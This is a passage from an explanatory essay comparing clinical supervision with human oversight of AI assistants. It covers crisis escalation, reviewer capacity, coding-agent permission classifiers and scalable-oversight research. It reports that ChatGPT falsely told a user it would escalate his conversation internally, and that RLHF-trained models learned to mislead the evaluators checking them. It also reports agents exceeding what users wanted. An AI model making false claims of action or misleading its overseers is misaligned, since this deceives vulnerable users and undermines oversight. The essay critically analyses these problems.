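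If OpenAI checked each user once a week with a detector as accurate as Sona's was in its benchmark test, it would correctly flag 1.2 million people and wrongly flag about 5.2 million. Reviewing every flagged person for five minutes would take about 530,000 hours a week, which would require nearly 18,000 clinicians each spending 30 hours a week on reviews.

In most of these conversations, then, the main safeguard is the chatbot's own reply. OpenAI estimates that an update in October 2025 cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it doesn't report how common they were before. If 10% were unsatisfactory before the update, 3.5% still would be, or 42,000 a week, assuming one reply to each person at risk. A starting rate of 1% would leave 4,200 a week.

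### What the companies do about a dangerous conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes several stages of review. Software picks out worrying conversations and accounts. Trained staff read the flagged material in context and either dismiss it, ban the account or pass it on for deeper investigation. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police.

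OpenAI handles suicide risk differently. ChatGPT shows crisis resources and encourages the user to contact someone. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", to protect users' privacy. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

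Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name a trusted contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the steps:

1. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation.
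4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, with advice on how to talk about it but nothing from the chat itself.

OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour but doesn't say how large the "small team" is. If 1% of the 1.2 million people had a trusted contact and each triggered one review a week, the team would have 12,000 cases a week, or about 71 an hour. At five minutes each, those cases would occupy 33 full-time reviewers, even with no false alarms. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to find.

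Anthropic and Google have described the first step of a similar ladder. In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025), Anthropic says that a classifier scans conversations with Claude for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and triggers a banner with crisis resources. Google announced in April 2026 that Gemini would offer one-touch access to a crisis hotline and keep it available for the rest of the conversation. In both cases, a person gets involved only if the user contacts a crisis service.

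Outsiders have found serious gaps in ChatGPT's notices to parents. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), published three days later, probably covers the same assessment. In November, a campaign group that posed as children found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases where it should have (*OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, Newsroom America, 2026).

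The 41% in that headline is the share of replies that the group judged harmful, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary teenagers get such replies. The missing notices are stronger evidence because a tester can check whether a message arrived, but they don't show which step failed. The detector may have missed the danger, or a reviewer may have dismissed it.

#### A case that reviewers saw

The best-documented dispute concerns violence rather than suicide. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a user who described gun violence to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. Months later, the user carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

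O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had found no "credible and imminent planning" in the account. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary says that OpenAI would now refer the same account. She also discloses that the attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the person's name became public.

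In this case the detector worked and people read what it found, but they failed when deciding what to do. The ban may also have made things worse for the reviewers, because they could no longer monitor someone they had just judged dangerous enough to exclude. By contrast, a clinic that escalates a patient tries to watch that patient more closely afterwards.

Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. A lower threshold will send the police to more of them, and some of those visits will frighten or endanger people who were only writing fiction or venting. The new criteria are also voluntary. In April, The Next Web (2026) noted that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats and that OpenAI could reverse the changes at any time.

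OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gives no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that it gives no baseline for comparison. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. They would be much more useful if they included how many cases reviewers considered and declined to refer, and how many of the people in those cases later turned out to be dangerous.

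Companies can count such cases when they have to. The law requires them to report child exploitation material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for the first half of 2026.

### What a clinic has and an assistant lacks

A treating clinician who reads something worrying can compare it with what the patient said last month and raise it at the next appointment. Nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is responsible for a particular user's care, and a reviewer there reads a stranger's messages, makes one decision and moves on to the next case.

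The company may also have little more than a user's email address. Therapy services usually collect a name, a location and an emergency contact. But even Sona's clinicians, who had phone numbers, reached fewer than half of the people with alerts. Trusted Contact helps with this, but only for people who set it up before they need it.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. They could have acted if they had known, so a notice to one of them might have helped. But she might not have confided in ChatGPT either if she had known it could send one.

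General assistants also handle many subjects besides mental health, which makes detection harder. A question about a fatal dose may come from a nurse, a novelist or a frightened parent. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a model that reads conversations and flags problems. In one example, a user asked for help with a message requesting a gift card from somebody else, and the model flagged possible emotional distress because the user's drafts mentioned it. The user may have been distressed or may have been inventing a sad story for a scam, and a therapist would have some idea which was true.

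Finally, users of therapy tools and users of general assistants consent to different things. At Grow Therapy, only designated quality reviewers and the client's own therapist may read individual conversations, according to Scult and colleagues. ChatGPT's users may not realise that anyone reads theirs. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people read real prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that Europe's top court has made the company that collects the data responsible for informing users. Users who accept having their prompts read to improve a model have not also agreed to let a stranger decide whether to call the police.

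When Grow pauses a client's chat for safety, the client can continue the conversation with a general assistant. Scult and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that, in their experience, clients see the benefit of a supervised tool, but they give no figures.

### Which clinical lessons hold up

#### Approving everything

Coding agents, which are AI programs that edit files and run commands on a user's computer, provide the clearest test of what happens when a person has to approve every step. By default, many of them ask for permission before doing anything that could cause damage.

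In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. As with Sonar's coaches, the approval rate alone can't show how carefully users check each request.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving on their own from approving each action (human-in-the-loop) to watching and stepping in (human-on-the-loop), apparently because they prefer it. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, which would explain some of the interruptions.

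This supports the case against approving everything, which is even less likely to work for general assistants than for therapy services. Grow could at least divide its transcripts among thousands of therapists who already know the clients, but ChatGPT has no comparable group.

#### Trusting the selector

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier that decides which actions to block. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The user is interrupted less often but depends on the classifier for the actions that matter most. The classifier may still be better than a person who approves almost everything, but knowing would require testing both on the same actions.

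A selector can also miss a problem that nobody set it up to find. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore didn't see how many disturbing conversations there were, and more accurate fraud detection would not have changed that.

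#### Reading a random sample

Clinicians auditing randomly chosen users would have to read more records for a general assistant than for a therapy app, because dangerous cases are rarer. The table shows how many users' records they would have to read to find about 60 people at risk, the same target as in the Ash calculation.

| Group | Share at risk | Records to read | Hours at five minutes each |
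|---|---|---|---|
| Ash conversations, for comparison | 1% | 6,000 | 500 |
| ChatGPT users: suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 40,000 | 3,300 |
| ChatGPT users: psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 86,000 | 7,100 |

The estimated hours for ChatGPT are too low because OpenAI's percentages are based on a user's whole week of conversations, which can take far longer than five minutes to read. At half an hour per user, the suicide audit would take 20,000 hours, or a month's work for 167 clinicians. That is expensive, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can afford it once or twice a year.

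Privacy is a better objection than cost. An audit would expose the conversations of tens of thousands of people who had shown no sign of danger. But if a company already has contractors read real conversations to improve its product, it is hard to argue that it can't read a sample to check whether its safeguards work. It could remove names first, ask users' permission, and publish the result.

#### Testing the reviewers

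People who review a general assistant's conversations need testing as much as clinicians who review therapy tools do. The Tumbler Ridge case suggests that the tests should also cover the criteria reviewers apply. If the rules required evidence of an imminent plan, even an alert reviewer would have reached the same decision in June 2025.

OpenAI could test its reviewers by mixing old cases into their queue without telling them the outcomes. The test would have to include plenty of alarming conversations that led to no harm, or reviewers could score well by referring everybody.

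Even good reviewers sometimes disagree. When psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A company that reports an error rate for its reviewers should therefore say whose judgement it treated as correct.

#### Having someone who can act

An AI assistant can tell a user that it is escalating a conversation when it is not. Fortune (2025) describes Allan Brooks, a man with no history of mental illness who spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks while talking to ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole conversation. According to Winsome Marketing, ChatGPT told Brooks that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI" and that people would treat it as a serious incident, but these claims were false.

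A false promise of help may be worse than none, because the user may wait for a reviewer instead of calling a friend. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, eventually helped Brooks break free of the delusion. Companies can test for false promises fairly easily by simulating users who ask the chatbot to report a problem and checking whether it invents a reporting system.

The notices that never reached parents are a later stage of the same problem. If a company promises that its product will alert someone in a crisis, families may watch less closely, just as a therapist may stop asking about suicide once software checks every message.

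### Work that people can't judge

Clinical supervision rests on the assumption that clinicians will usually recognise a bad reply when they read one. Scholich, Barr and colleagues give some support for this in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*. They asked 17 licensed therapists to answer messages from two invented clients and then comment on chatbots' replies to the same messages. The therapists readily noticed that the chatbots gave advice before asking enough questions.

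The counts support this. On average, the therapists asked the client to elaborate 6.6 times and made 3 suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. The chatbots dated from May 2024, so the study provides little evidence about current ones. But it does show that a trained reader can find this kind of fault in a few pages of text.

General assistants also write security software, mathematical proofs and research plans. A well-rested reviewer with plenty of time may read every line of such work and still be unable to tell whether it is right, and more staff and better alerts don't solve this problem.

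Training a model to win human approval can make its errors harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to produce answers that evaluators would approve. The models became more convincing but no more accurate. People given three to ten minutes per answer accepted incorrect answers more often than before the training, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. Therapy chatbots have a familiar fault of flattering their users, but in this study the models misled the people who were supposed to check them.

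#### How scalable oversight began

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the problem, focusing mainly on evaluations that take too long to repeat often. In its example, the owner of a cleaning robot could judge the robot properly by inspecting the house for hours, but the robot needs feedback far more often than the owner could do this. If it learns from a quicker check, such as whether the owner can see any mess, it may learn to hide the mess.

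One proposal in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is to give a system its true score on only a small share of its tasks and have it learn to predict the score on the rest. Clinicians do much the same when they check an LLM judge against a sample of their own ratings. This works as long as someone can give the sample a true score.

Later methods are meant to help the person who gives that score. In one, called critique, a second model lists possible faults in an answer and the person checks each of them. Checking whether line 40 of a program fails on an empty file is easier than finding that fault in a thousand lines. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that reviewers working with a critic model wrote more complete critiques of code than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. OpenAI's conversation reader, which flagged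 the gift card message, similarly gives a reason with each flag, so that a person can reject a bad flag.

Another method is debate, in which two models argue for different answers, each tries to expose the other's mistakes, and a person who knows less than either decides who is right. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Debaters could quote the story, and lying was harder because the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Many real disputes lack this check because no text settles them.

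How well such methods work depends on how much stronger the supervised model is. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested weaker models overseeing stronger ones in four games. The gap between them was 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where the stronger player would be expected to score about 91%. The overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debate, but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in code. The choice of method made a large difference, though no people took part and games are a rough stand-in for real work.

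#### Judging research proposals

Safety research is an awkward case because companies would like AI to help with it, but nobody can quickly check whether a research idea is good. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can choose the better of two safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the researchers estimate that humans would match 77%. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports a rerun of the test in November, in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

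The sample of 92 pairs is too small to establish that the apparent decline is real. A score of 60% is about 55 correct choices, and the plausible range for the model's true ability is roughly 50% to 69%, so the best model may have been little better than chance. A newer model that scored slightly below 50% may also be no worse than one that scored slightly above it. The test does suggest that models which write excellent code and proofs have not become correspondingly good at this kind of judgement. A laboratory that used one to decide which proposals its researchers should read would be relying on a very weak selector.

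At the human figure of 77%, people would disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, much like the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies. So safety researchers don't seem to disagree much more than clinicians do. They differ more in how easily they can check their judgments. A clinician who is unsure about a patient can phone, ask a direct question, and look at next week's PHQ-9. A researcher who picks the wrong proposal may not find out for a year, and may never learn how the rejected one would have turned out.

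Some other expert work is easier to check than therapy. A proof checker can verify every step of a long mathematical argument, and a programmer can run tests on code that she doesn't fully understand. People still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted and that the tests cover what matters, but this takes much less reading. There is no equivalent of a proof checker for therapy or for choosing a research plan.
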